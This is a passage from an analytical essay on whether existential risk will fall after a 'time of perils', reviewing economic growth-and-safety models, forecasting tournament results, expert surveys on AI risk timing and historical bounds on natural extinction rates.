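Nearly all of the value in the larger entries comes from the safe period. With a perilous period of two centuries and a later hazard of 0.1%, the cut adds 2 points to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century, and if it does, it can expect 999 more. Multiplying these gives a benefit of about 16 centuries. (Thorstad's prose gives 160, but his formula and table give 16.) If the perilous period lasts 50 centuries, humanity is very unlikely to reach the safe period, and the benefit falls back to a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares someone who faces a 20% daily chance of dying over a weekend with someone who faces it every day for a year. The first should work hard to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the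 time left.

The possibility of a short perilous period can matter even to someone who thinks it unlikely. If they give a 10% chance to the case in which the cut in risk is worth 160 centuries, they should value the cut at about 16 centuries, even if its benefit is negligible in every other case. The result therefore depends heavily on the probability that the hazard will fall, which the model provides no evidence about.

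### Small changes in the odds of a very long future

Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (one in 100 million) is worth at least 100 million lives. He assumed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that this reduction is larger than it sounds, because even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years requires an average risk below about two in a million per century. If this century's risk is 15–20%, as some people estimate, it would have to fall about a hundred thousandfold.

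This objection works well against a constant hazard but less well against a falling one, because an average doesn't show when the risk occurs. About 82 centuries at 20% risk per century, followed by no risk, would also give a one in 100 million chance of surviving the billion years. Thorstad largely sets the time of perils aside in that paper, so the disagreement with Bostrom is again about how the hazard changes over time.

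Thorstad also shows that other existential risks lower the value of reducing any one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost-effectiveness of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%, assuming humanity would otherwise last a million years. In one of their models, each year of life saved costs $18–50. Thorstad recalculates this with a total existential risk of 20% a century and gets $7,100–20,000, because something else would soon kill most of the people the programme saves. With a total risk of 1% a century, the cost is $18–50 again. Reducing one risk is therefore worth far more if the others will also fall.

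### When technology alone sets the hazard

Trammell and Aschenbrenner try to explain why the hazard would fall. In their first model, which leaves out policy, the hazard depends only on the level of technology, and technology keeps advancing. If advanced technology never brings the hazard close enough to zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so moving faster cannot worsen the odds of long-run survival. If advanced technology does bring the hazard close enough to zero, moving faster means spending less time at each dangerous level. For example, humanity has a 61% chance of surviving a stage with a hazard of 0.5% a year if the stage lasts a century, and a 78% chance if it lasts fifty years. The speed-up might raise the hazard at first, and people living through it could easily think the long-run outlook had got worse.

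Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because it fixes the hazard at a positive level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the development of biotechnology again. If this kept happening, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

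The argument gives no reason to think that advanced technology will be safe. It also applies only if everything speeds up together, including the technologies and institutions that reduce risk. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, dividing the danger by the square of the time elapsed. If technology makes the danger grow as the square root of time, cumulative risk is finite. If faster progress makes it grow as time to the power of 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. Speeding up dangerous inventions but not the defences against them could therefore be disastrous.

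### A planner who gives up consumption for safety

Their main model adds a planner who governs the whole world. Technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a constant rate. The planner lets them consume a share *x* of this, so actual consumption is *A* times *x*. The rest goes on safety, which could mean paying for pandemic detection or forgoing profitable but risky methods of production. The hazard is

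hazard = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β

where *k* is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the danger if policy stays the same, and β is how strongly restraint reduces it. The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard, and halving *x* cuts it to a quarter. If technology doubles and the planner keeps consumption where it was, *x* halves, and the combined effect is to halve the hazard.

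The model requires β to be larger than α, meaning that a society that spent all of its growth on safety would become safer. Otherwise, the hazard can fall towards zero only if consumption does too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner count as destroying civilisation by other means.

The planner's preferences depend on γ (gamma), the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1.5, an extra dollar does someone about 35% as much good after their consumption doubles. The planner also discounts future wellbeing, by 2% a year in the simulation, so it has no special concern for the distant future.

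While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable and they have relatively little to lose, so the planner accepts every new technology without restriction, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and the future they could lose matters more, so the planner eventually starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve. Some have proposed a similar curve for pollution, which may get worse as a country industrialises and improve once its people are rich enough to care about it.

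In this model, whether a falling hazard falls fast enough depends on γ. On the best path, the benefit of consuming 1% more equals the expected loss from the extra risk, which is proportional to the hazard multiplied by the value of the future.

- If γ is above 1, the benefit of 1% more consumption shrinks towards zero as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard therefore has to shrink as well. It does so exponentially, and humanity may survive indefinitely.
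- If γ is exactly 1, the benefit of 1% more consumption stays the same, and the value of the future grows steadily. The hazard falls in proportion to one over time, which is too slow to prevent eventual catastrophe.
- If γ is below 1, the benefit and the value of the future grow at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a positive level and catastrophe is again certain.

Survival is thus possible only if γ exceeds 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. But economists estimate γ from choices people make at ordinary incomes, and the result holds only if γ stays above 1 at incomes nobody has ever had.

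Growth also has to continue. With the simulation's values, if technology advanced only as a power of time, that power would have to be greater than five for there to be any chance of indefinite survival. If progress were slower, people would not become rich soon enough to buy the safety they need.

### What the simulation shows

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology advances by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

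In this model, risk is front-loaded, but on a scale of centuries. Annual risk peaks about 25 years from now at a little under 0.2%, then takes roughly another century to fall back to its present level. The chance of catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 14%. Only a third of the remaining cumulative risk falls in that period, and about 70% falls within three centuries.

These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present hazard to match the Stern Review's figure and chose other values partly to make the curve easy to see. The simulated planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, whereas real governments already spend something while the hazard may still be rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that a small change to the hazard function removes this mismatch without affecting the long-run results.

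In another simulation, technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead, becoming about 22% more advanced. Humanity then skips ten years of exposure to a risk of roughly 0.1% a year, and its chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. Faster growth can also help if people expect it, because a richer future gives them more reason to protect it now. But 0.7 points is a modest gain from a decade of progress, and a safety measure that cut this century's hazard by a tenth would raise the chance of survival slightly more.

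In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is more careful than claiming that faster growth is always safer, because it allows that growth can be too fast.

### When the danger comes from new technology

The case for speed is weaker for transition risks, which come from introducing a technology rather than living with it. If humanity makes the same technological progress in half the time, it is exposed to these risks for half as many years. If going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total risk is unchanged. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total risk doubles.

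The economist Charles Jones has used models of this kind to study the trade-off between growth and survival. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, both his 2016 "Russian roulette" model and his 2024 model of AI imply that the speed of growth does not affect the total risk of reaching a given level of technology. For example, if each doubling of technology carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, ten doublings carry an 18% chance, whether they take a century or a millennium. The way to avoid further risk is to stop growing, and when γ is above 1, Jones's planner eventually does so, because people become so rich that further growth is not worth the added risk.

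In both models, people care more about safety as they get richer, yet the models give opposite advice. If existing technology is dangerous, people should keep the economy growing until they can afford to make that technology safe. If only new technology is dangerous, they should let the economy grow until they are comfortable and then stop developing new technology. If misaligned AI is the largest single danger, as in estimates like Ord's, much of the risk looks more like the second case, which is Jones's, at least until AI exists and people have to live with it.

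Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that policy can restore some of the case for faster technological change. A planner facing faster change would take more precautions, and with the simulation's values this can outweigh even a quadrupling of the yearly risk. But the result assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new pathogens works like this, since it costs the same however many laboratories might have a leak, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster change could raise or lower transition risk, and that complete stagnation is safest if all the danger comes from change.

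### Whether the model answers its critics

Thorstad regards an earlier draft, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2020, as one of the best arguments for the time of perils. The draft models a society that divides its workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety, with a hazard that rises with the quantity of goods. Thorstad objects in *High risk, low reward* that hardly anyone who worries about existential risk thinks consumption causes most of it. The main dangers come from technology, such as advances in machine learning and in the synthesis of biological material. Technology also helps produce goods and safety, so results about consumption do not necessarily apply to technology. Thorstad adds that more work on safety may achieve little with current technology, and that new safety technology can itself be dangerous.

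Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the 2024 model is robust to this criticism. The model does address the point about consumption, since technology now raises the hazard directly unless policy changes. The rest of the criticism still applies, because β may not be larger than α. If new technology gets harder to control faster than growing wealth can pay for the controls, the hazard won't fall, however much people want it to. The model assumes that a growing economy can afford enough safety, and reasoning about preferences can't show that this is true of engineered pathogens or hostile AI.

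Some safety may be cheap. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley think that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade could reduce the decade's existential risk from 1.85% to 1.75% or less, a relative cut of about 5% for less than a thousandth of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that β would have to be at least 87 for so little spending to have this effect, compared with 2 in their simulation. But this estimate concerns the first and easiest precautions, and gives little idea of how hard it would be to remove the last of the risk.

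### Real governments and the single planner

If safety is so cheap, a sensible planner would already have bought much more of it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, reports Jones's 2025 estimate of how much the world should spend to reduce existential risk from AI. Jones starts with what people will pay to avoid small chances of death. Even if future generations count for nothing, his main estimate is over 8% of GDP a year, and some versions of his calculation justify spending 1%. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of its output. That figure is probably much too low because it leaves out regulation and work on smaller disasters, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to match Jones's figures.

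Leigh's explanation is that the people who pay for safety receive little of the benefit. Future generations have the most to lose but cannot vote or pay. Each country would like the others to bear the cost. Companies keep the profits from more capable technology, but much of the benefit of making it safe goes to their rivals and the public.

The single planner has none of these problems, so the model does not show that rival states would reach safety. In a simple extension of the model, twenty equal countries are each responsible for a twentieth of the hazard, and each government cares only about its own people and makes no deals with the others. Every country then bears the full cost of its own restraint but gets only a twentieth of the benefit. With the simulation's other numbers unchanged, the hazard still rises and then falls. But the countries start to hold back about a century later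 than the planner would, the hazard peaks at about 1.6% a year, and the chance of surviving from today onwards drops from 65% to about 2%.

A Kuznets curve can therefore exist without offering much hope of survival. Thorstad argues that uniting the world would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to its governments, which he considers far too little. In this calculation, a factor of twenty accounts for most of the difference between probable survival and near-certain catastrophe, although the starting hazard is only about half the 20% a century he has in mind. Real countries, however, can make agreements, and Currie (2026), in *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, finds that competing developers may stop racing once they are rich enough, though often not at the point that would be best for everyone.

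In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that a higher risk of human extinction gives people less reason to invest in preventing it. People who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but having children doesn't protect against extinction. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people more impatient, so they place less value on the future benefits of prevention.

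This is true of a fixed reduction in risk, say a tenth of a percentage point, because the future it protects is less likely to happen. It is not generally true of a proportional reduction. If people already discount the future by 2% a year, raising the hazard from 0.1% to 1% a year lowers the value of a steady future by about 30%. But a programme that removes a tenth of the hazard then removes ten times as much risk, so it becomes about seven times as valuable. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner already takes the impatience into account and still ends up spending heavily on safety. The failure to cooperate looks like the more serious obstacle.

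Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their results depend on good policy, and that policy failures could reduce or even reverse the benefit of faster progress. They call for research on how governments go wrong in regulating risky technology. They also think that slowing down all technology would be safer only if a policy failure were both severe and lasting. They do not regard their results as an argument against regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely by leading them to choose strict regulation sooner.

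### When nobody knows the hazard

All of these models treat the hazard as known. If it is unknown, the estimated hazard falls as humanity survives, even if the world gets no safer, because survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 20% a century forever or practically zero. After 50 centuries, humanity would almost certainly be extinct in the first case and alive in the second, so its overall chance of surviving that long is about half. A constant hazard of 1.4% a century would give the same chance, even though the estimated risk for the first century is 10% and the true hazard is either 20% or practically zero.

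| If humanity is still alive at the start of | Chance that the hazard is 20% | Estimated risk for that century |
|---|---|---|
| Century 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Century 6 | 25% | 4.9% |
| Century 11 | 10% | 1.9% |
| Century 21 | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Century 51 | 1 in 70,000 | 3 in a million |

Weitzman's result is the equivalent for interest rates, and economists have argued about it because the answer can depend on how they compare costs at different dates. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that the effective rate rises over time if projects are compared by their expected value at the end instead of at the start. This problem does not arise for survival, because the chance of surviving 50 centuries is the average of the chances in each case, weighted by how likely each case is.

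Treating the falling estimate as a real fall in the hazard would greatly exaggerate the value of making this century safer. Suppose the hazard is either 20% or 0.01% a century, again with even odds, and never changes. The expected future is about 5,000 centuries long, and this century's risk is about 10%. Removing a tenth of that risk seems to add about 1% of the expected future, or more than 50 centuries, but the true benefit is a tenth of a century. Nearly all the extra survival occurs in the dangerous world, where humanity would soon die out anyway. The long future is almost entirely in the safe world, which was hardly at risk. The people saved this century would have a long future only if the hazard itself later fell.

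Uncertainty about dates can also make the estimated risk fall gradually, but in that case the risk itself may really fall. If the only danger is a single transition with a 50% chance of catastrophe, and the transition has a one in three chance of happening in the next century, the estimated risk for that century is about 17%. As time passes without the transition, people might reasonably think it less and less likely to happen in any particular century, so there is no date by which they can expect to be safe. But once it happens, if humanity survives, the danger is over.

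Shulman applies Weitzman's result to a real improvement of this kind, the robustly safe state that he thinks humanity will probably reach. If humanity were certain to reach it, his guess at the remaining risk would give us 100 million years on average. A 50% chance of reaching it gives about 50 million years, and a 1% chance gives a million. Dismissing the long future because of existential risk therefore requires being more than 99% sure that humanity will never become safe, which Shulman finds implausible. He is right that such confidence would need a very strong argument, but Weitzman's averaging doesn't show that safety is likely.

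## What forecasters and surveyed experts say about when the risk falls

The useful evidence on the timing of existential risk comes from a few projects that asked the same people about several dates. Most published estimates have one date or none. A forecast for a single date gives only the total risk up to that date, so it can't show whether the risk is concentrated early.

### The 2022 tournament

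The best-known forecasting exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term questions, and 80 experts. The institute found the experts by contacting university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. It picked the applicants with the most expertise: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 in long-run risks generally.

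*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them with others in their own group and later in mixed teams. They could revise their answers along the way. Because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers paid for persuasive arguments, for accurate forecasts of smaller events that might lead to disaster, and for guessing what other participants would say, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. The last method, called reciprocal scoring, applied to every question about dates after 2030. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had argued for it as a way to test judgments about the distant future. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully, but it rewards them for knowing the crowd's opinion, which may be wrong.

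A "catastrophe" in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and "extinction" meant the population falling below 5,000. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, says the experts put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while the superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind.

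### Turning dates into hazard rates

Suppose that someone at the end of 2026 puts the chance of extinction at 2% by the end of 2050 and 6% by the end of 2100. The 98% chance of surviving the first 24 years implies an annual risk of about 0.084%. If humanity survives to the end of 2050, its chance of surviving the next fifty years is 0.94 ÷ 0.98, or 95.9%, which implies an annual risk of about 0.083%. The annual risk is nearly the same in both periods, so this forecast does not concentrate risk in the near future. If the answer for 2100 had been 3%, the annual risk after 2050 would have been only about a quarter of the earlier rate.

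Rose Hadshar and the institute published the tournament's medians for 2030, 2050 and 2100. The table converts them the same way, counting from the end of October 2022, when participants stopped updating their forecasts, to the end of each of those years.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause (superforecasters) | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 0.11% |
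| Catastrophe, nuclear (superforecasters) | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| Catastrophe, AI (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Catastrophe, AI (AI experts) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Extinction, any cause (superforecasters) | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.001% | 0.015% | 0.014% |
| Extinction, nuclear (superforecasters) | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.0001% | 0.0005% | 0.0013% |
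| Extinction, AI (superforecasters) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.00001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| Extinction, AI (AI experts) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.002% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction, natural causes (superforecasters) | 0.0004% | 0.0014% | 0.0043% | 0.00005% | 0.00005% | 0.00006% |

The natural hazard is nearly constant, as expected if the chance of an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption changes little from decade to decade. The superforecasters' hazard of extinction from any cause rises more than tenfold after 2030 and then stays level until 2100. Their hazard of extinction from AI is still rising after 2050. None of these hazards seems to be high now and about to fall.

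The AI experts' forecasts come closer to showing risk concentrated in the near future, because their implied hazard of extinction from AI peaks between 2031 and 2050 and then falls by over a quarter. But this fall depends on a small difference between round numbers. If the hazard had stayed level after 2050, their median forecast for 2100 would have been about 3.7% instead of 3%. The medians for different dates may also come from different people, so the hazards calculated from them may not match any one participant's view.

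Engineered pathogens are missing from the table because the institute asked about them only for 2100. Its funders worried that detailed questions might spread dangerous information, so it asked about them in a separate survey after the tournament. The superforecasters gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens and a 0.01% chance of extinction. These forecasts for a single date don't show whether they expected the danger to peak.

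Ord's estimates also have a single end date. He puts existential risk from all causes at one in six over the century to 2120, with nuclear war contributing only 0.1 percentage points. That averages 0.18% a year, but the estimate is equally compatible with a steady risk and with one concentrated in the next twenty years. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the figures are only meant to "show the right order of magnitude".

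In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that some risks had risen and others had fallen within about five years. He thought the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming had come to look less likely. But he thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race had raised the risk of nuclear war. The lessons of COVID-19 were mixed, since the pandemic exposed weak institutions but also led to better vaccine technology.

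### Forecasts beyond 2100

Few forecasters have addressed the period after 2100, which the time of perils hypothesis is largely about. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the 78 superforecasters who answered gave median extinction probabilities of 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the 23 AI experts gave medians of 6% and 7%.

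If AGI arrives in 2050, the superforecasters' answers imply a hazard of 0.02% a year for the rest of this century and throughout the next. They are treating AI as a state risk, which lasts as long as the technology does. The experts' answers imply a hazard of 0.12% a year until 2100 and 0.01% a year after that, which fits a transition risk. This is the best evidence in the tournament that anyone expected the danger from AI to pass, but it comes from only 23 people. When asked about AI that raises world output by 15% in a year, rather than about AGI, the experts answered 3% and 5%, which implies a much smaller fall in the hazard.

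A later project had 22 people who disagreed about AI work through their differences. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their views on the next thousand years were much closer. Karger says the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI over that period, and the sceptics gave 30%.

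On these numbers, the concerned group's hazard is about 0.3% a year until 2100 and about a tenth of that afterwards. The sceptics' hazard starts close to zero and rises to about 0.04% a year, slightly above the concerned group's later hazard. The comparison is rough, because the thousand-year question also included disasters that at least halve the population and greatly reduce wellbeing. Still, Karger seems right that much of the disagreement is about timing. Many of the sceptics apparently think the dangerous period has yet to start, rather than that humanity will reliably avoid it. Even the concerned group's later hazard is about 3% a century, far above Shulman's guess of one in a million.

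In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or similar outcomes from AI, one of which was limited to the next hundred years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, all three had medians of 5% or 10%. Taken literally, this would be much stronger support for front-loading, because nearly all of the risk would fall within a century. A simpler explanation is that respondents chose the same round number and paid little attention to the time limit.

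### How the date of advanced AI shapes the forecasts

AI accounts for much of the risk in these forecasts, so the timing of the risk depends heavily on when people expect advanced AI. The institute now tracks these expectations through a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel includes 339 experts chosen from industry, academia and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

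*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, they gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Together, these forecasts imply a 20% chance of arrival in each of the four periods below. The last column assumes, purely for illustration, that the arrival carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and that there is no danger before or after.

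| Period | Chance that AGI arrives | Implied hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026–2039 | 20% | 0.07% |
| 2040–2050 | 20% | 0.09% |
| 2051–2065 | 20% | 0.07% |
| 2066–2100 | 20% | 0.03% |

The hazard falls after 2065, even with no improvement in AI safety, because the dangerous moment, AGI's arrival, has probably passed by then. If AGI instead carried a constant risk of 0.05% a year for as long as it existed, the same arrival dates would give a hazard that rises throughout the century, to about 0.04% a year by 2100. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore disagree about whether risk is concentrated in the near future.

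The panel's next survey, in May and June 2026, is the newest with several dates for a very large disaster. It asked about AI killing more than 10% of people within five years, under different assumptions about progress. With slow progress, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and with rapid progress it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians:

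| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

With rapid progress, the hazard is high almost immediately and halves after 2050. The risk is therefore front-loaded, but only mildly. If the hazard had stayed at its early level, the risk by 2100 would have been about 14% instead of 10%, and the hazard after 2050 still amounts to about 10% a century. Forecasters thought rapid progress was more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before one killed a tenth of humanity, which would lower the hazard if governments responded in time.

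Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

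Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their average rating of how important AI is likely to be by 2040 from 7.5 to 7.9 on a ten-point scale, and the experts raised theirs from 7.9 to 8.1. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

The effect of earlier AI on the total risk is less clear. Astral Codex Ten argues that it should make little difference to the tournament's figures, because most participants already expected AGI by 2100. In that case, earlier AI would mostly make the risk come sooner. But the superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey raised their forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume AGI by 2070. At least in their view, the date of AGI affects the amount of risk before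 2100 as well as its timing. Comparing the expert medians from 2022 and 2026 can't resolve this, because different panels answered different questions.

### What people mean by doom

Many of the most quoted risk estimates don't indicate when the risk falls. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* collects several estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, but none has a date attached. Some people use the term for extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control. Elon Musk has put the chance at around 20%, Anthropic's head Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, though Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses.

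Looser definitions also make the danger look more immediate. A panel of 272 experts convened by researchers at MIT counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the panel considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to reach that level within five years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Humanity would easily survive most such events, and might even become safer if they prompted precautions.

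Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe. A permanent global dictatorship would count toward Ord's one in six but not toward the tournament superforecasters' 1%, so the two estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes.

### How far to trust the numbers

People are bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, asking for odds instead of percentages made the estimates of extinction about a million times lower. Superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and are probably less affected, but Karger says nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to less than 0.5%, while their separate answer for all causes was 1%. Medians don't have to add up, and there may be other dangers, but the discrepancy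 is as large as most of the declines in hazard in the forecasts.

Respondents also select themselves. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about existential risk is common. Half of the experts and about a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end. Peter McCluskey, a participating superforecaster who was unusually worried about AI, noticed no one with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with. He also thought 59 questions were too many to discuss properly.

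Karger and colleagues suggest that participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future because they might soon be embarrassed by a wrong prediction. If so, the experts' hazard rises after 2030 partly because bold predictions about later years felt safer to make. But someone who expected dangerous AI to arrive after 2030 could reasonably give the same answers, and the forecasts alone can't show which explanation is right.

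Past accuracy gives little guidance about whom to believe. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on the 38 resolved questions that the Forecasting Research Institute scored, and people's accuracy had no significant correlation with their views on long-run risk. The participants who were best at reciprocal scoring, which tests how well people predict others' forecasts, did give lower risk estimates. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. However, Hadshar notes that the superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often talk among themselves.

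The next set of questions, including several about the pace of AI, resolves in 2030. The extinction forecasts will never get a useful score, because nobody would be left to check them after an extinction, and humanity's survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI over the experts' 3% by a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

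## What the historical record of disasters, wars and states can show

Historical records avoid some weaknesses of forecasts because they consist of what did or didn't happen. Humans have survived natural disasters for hundreds of thousands of years, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Records like these limit how high a hazard can have been, but showing that the hazard has fallen takes much more data.

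### The natural rate of extinction

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates natural extinction risk using only the length of time humanity has survived, which reflects every natural danger, known or unknown. Adding up the probabilities of listed dangers, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, could miss a danger that nobody has thought of.

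The following bounds assume a constant yearly rate of human extinction. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the rate were one in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If it were one in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. The genus *Homo*, which also includes Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, is about two million years old. Applying the same one-in-ten standard to the genus gives the tightest bound, less than one in 870,000 a year, or about one in 8,700 a century.

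The tightest bound is the least secure. Somewhat higher rates remain possible, because things with a one-in-ten chance happen fairly often. Although the genus Homo has survived for two million years, every species in it except ours has died out.

A more general worry about this method is that only survivors can look back, so people will always find that their ancestors survived, however dangerous the past was. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because the evidence has to be compatible with someone being there to see it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this bias matters using four models of how long a species takes to become able to study its own past.

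In the simplest model, that ability arrives by chance, with the same probability each year. However small that probability is, allowing for the bias loosens the bounds by less than a factor of two. If natural extinction rates were very high, the few species that ever produced scientists would have produced them unusually fast. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, for example, those scientists would find that their species was about 1,000 years old, so our own history of 200,000 years is still evidence of a low rate.

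This reasoning fails if science always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, because every species with scientists would then have a long history, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such a fixed timetable is implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing seems to have varied a lot.

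They also compare the bounds with evidence that depends much less on human survival. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every 6 million. By the highest estimate for mammals, a typical species has a one in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. This rate is well within the bounds from *Homo sapiens* alone but slightly above the bound of one in 870,000 from the whole genus, which is another reason to treat the genus figure as approximate.

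The method does not apply to man-made risks, because it works only for dangers that have stayed the same or shrunk throughout the period. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 of its 200,000 years. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, those odds imply an extinction risk for 1962 more than four times the most cautious upper bound on natural risk. The bound is still useful for dangers that are partly natural. If natural disease now has a one in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, modern conditions such as air travel must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous.

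The natural record therefore supports the first premise of the time of perils argument, that technology raised the hazard from a very low level. It provides no evidence that the hazard will fall again.

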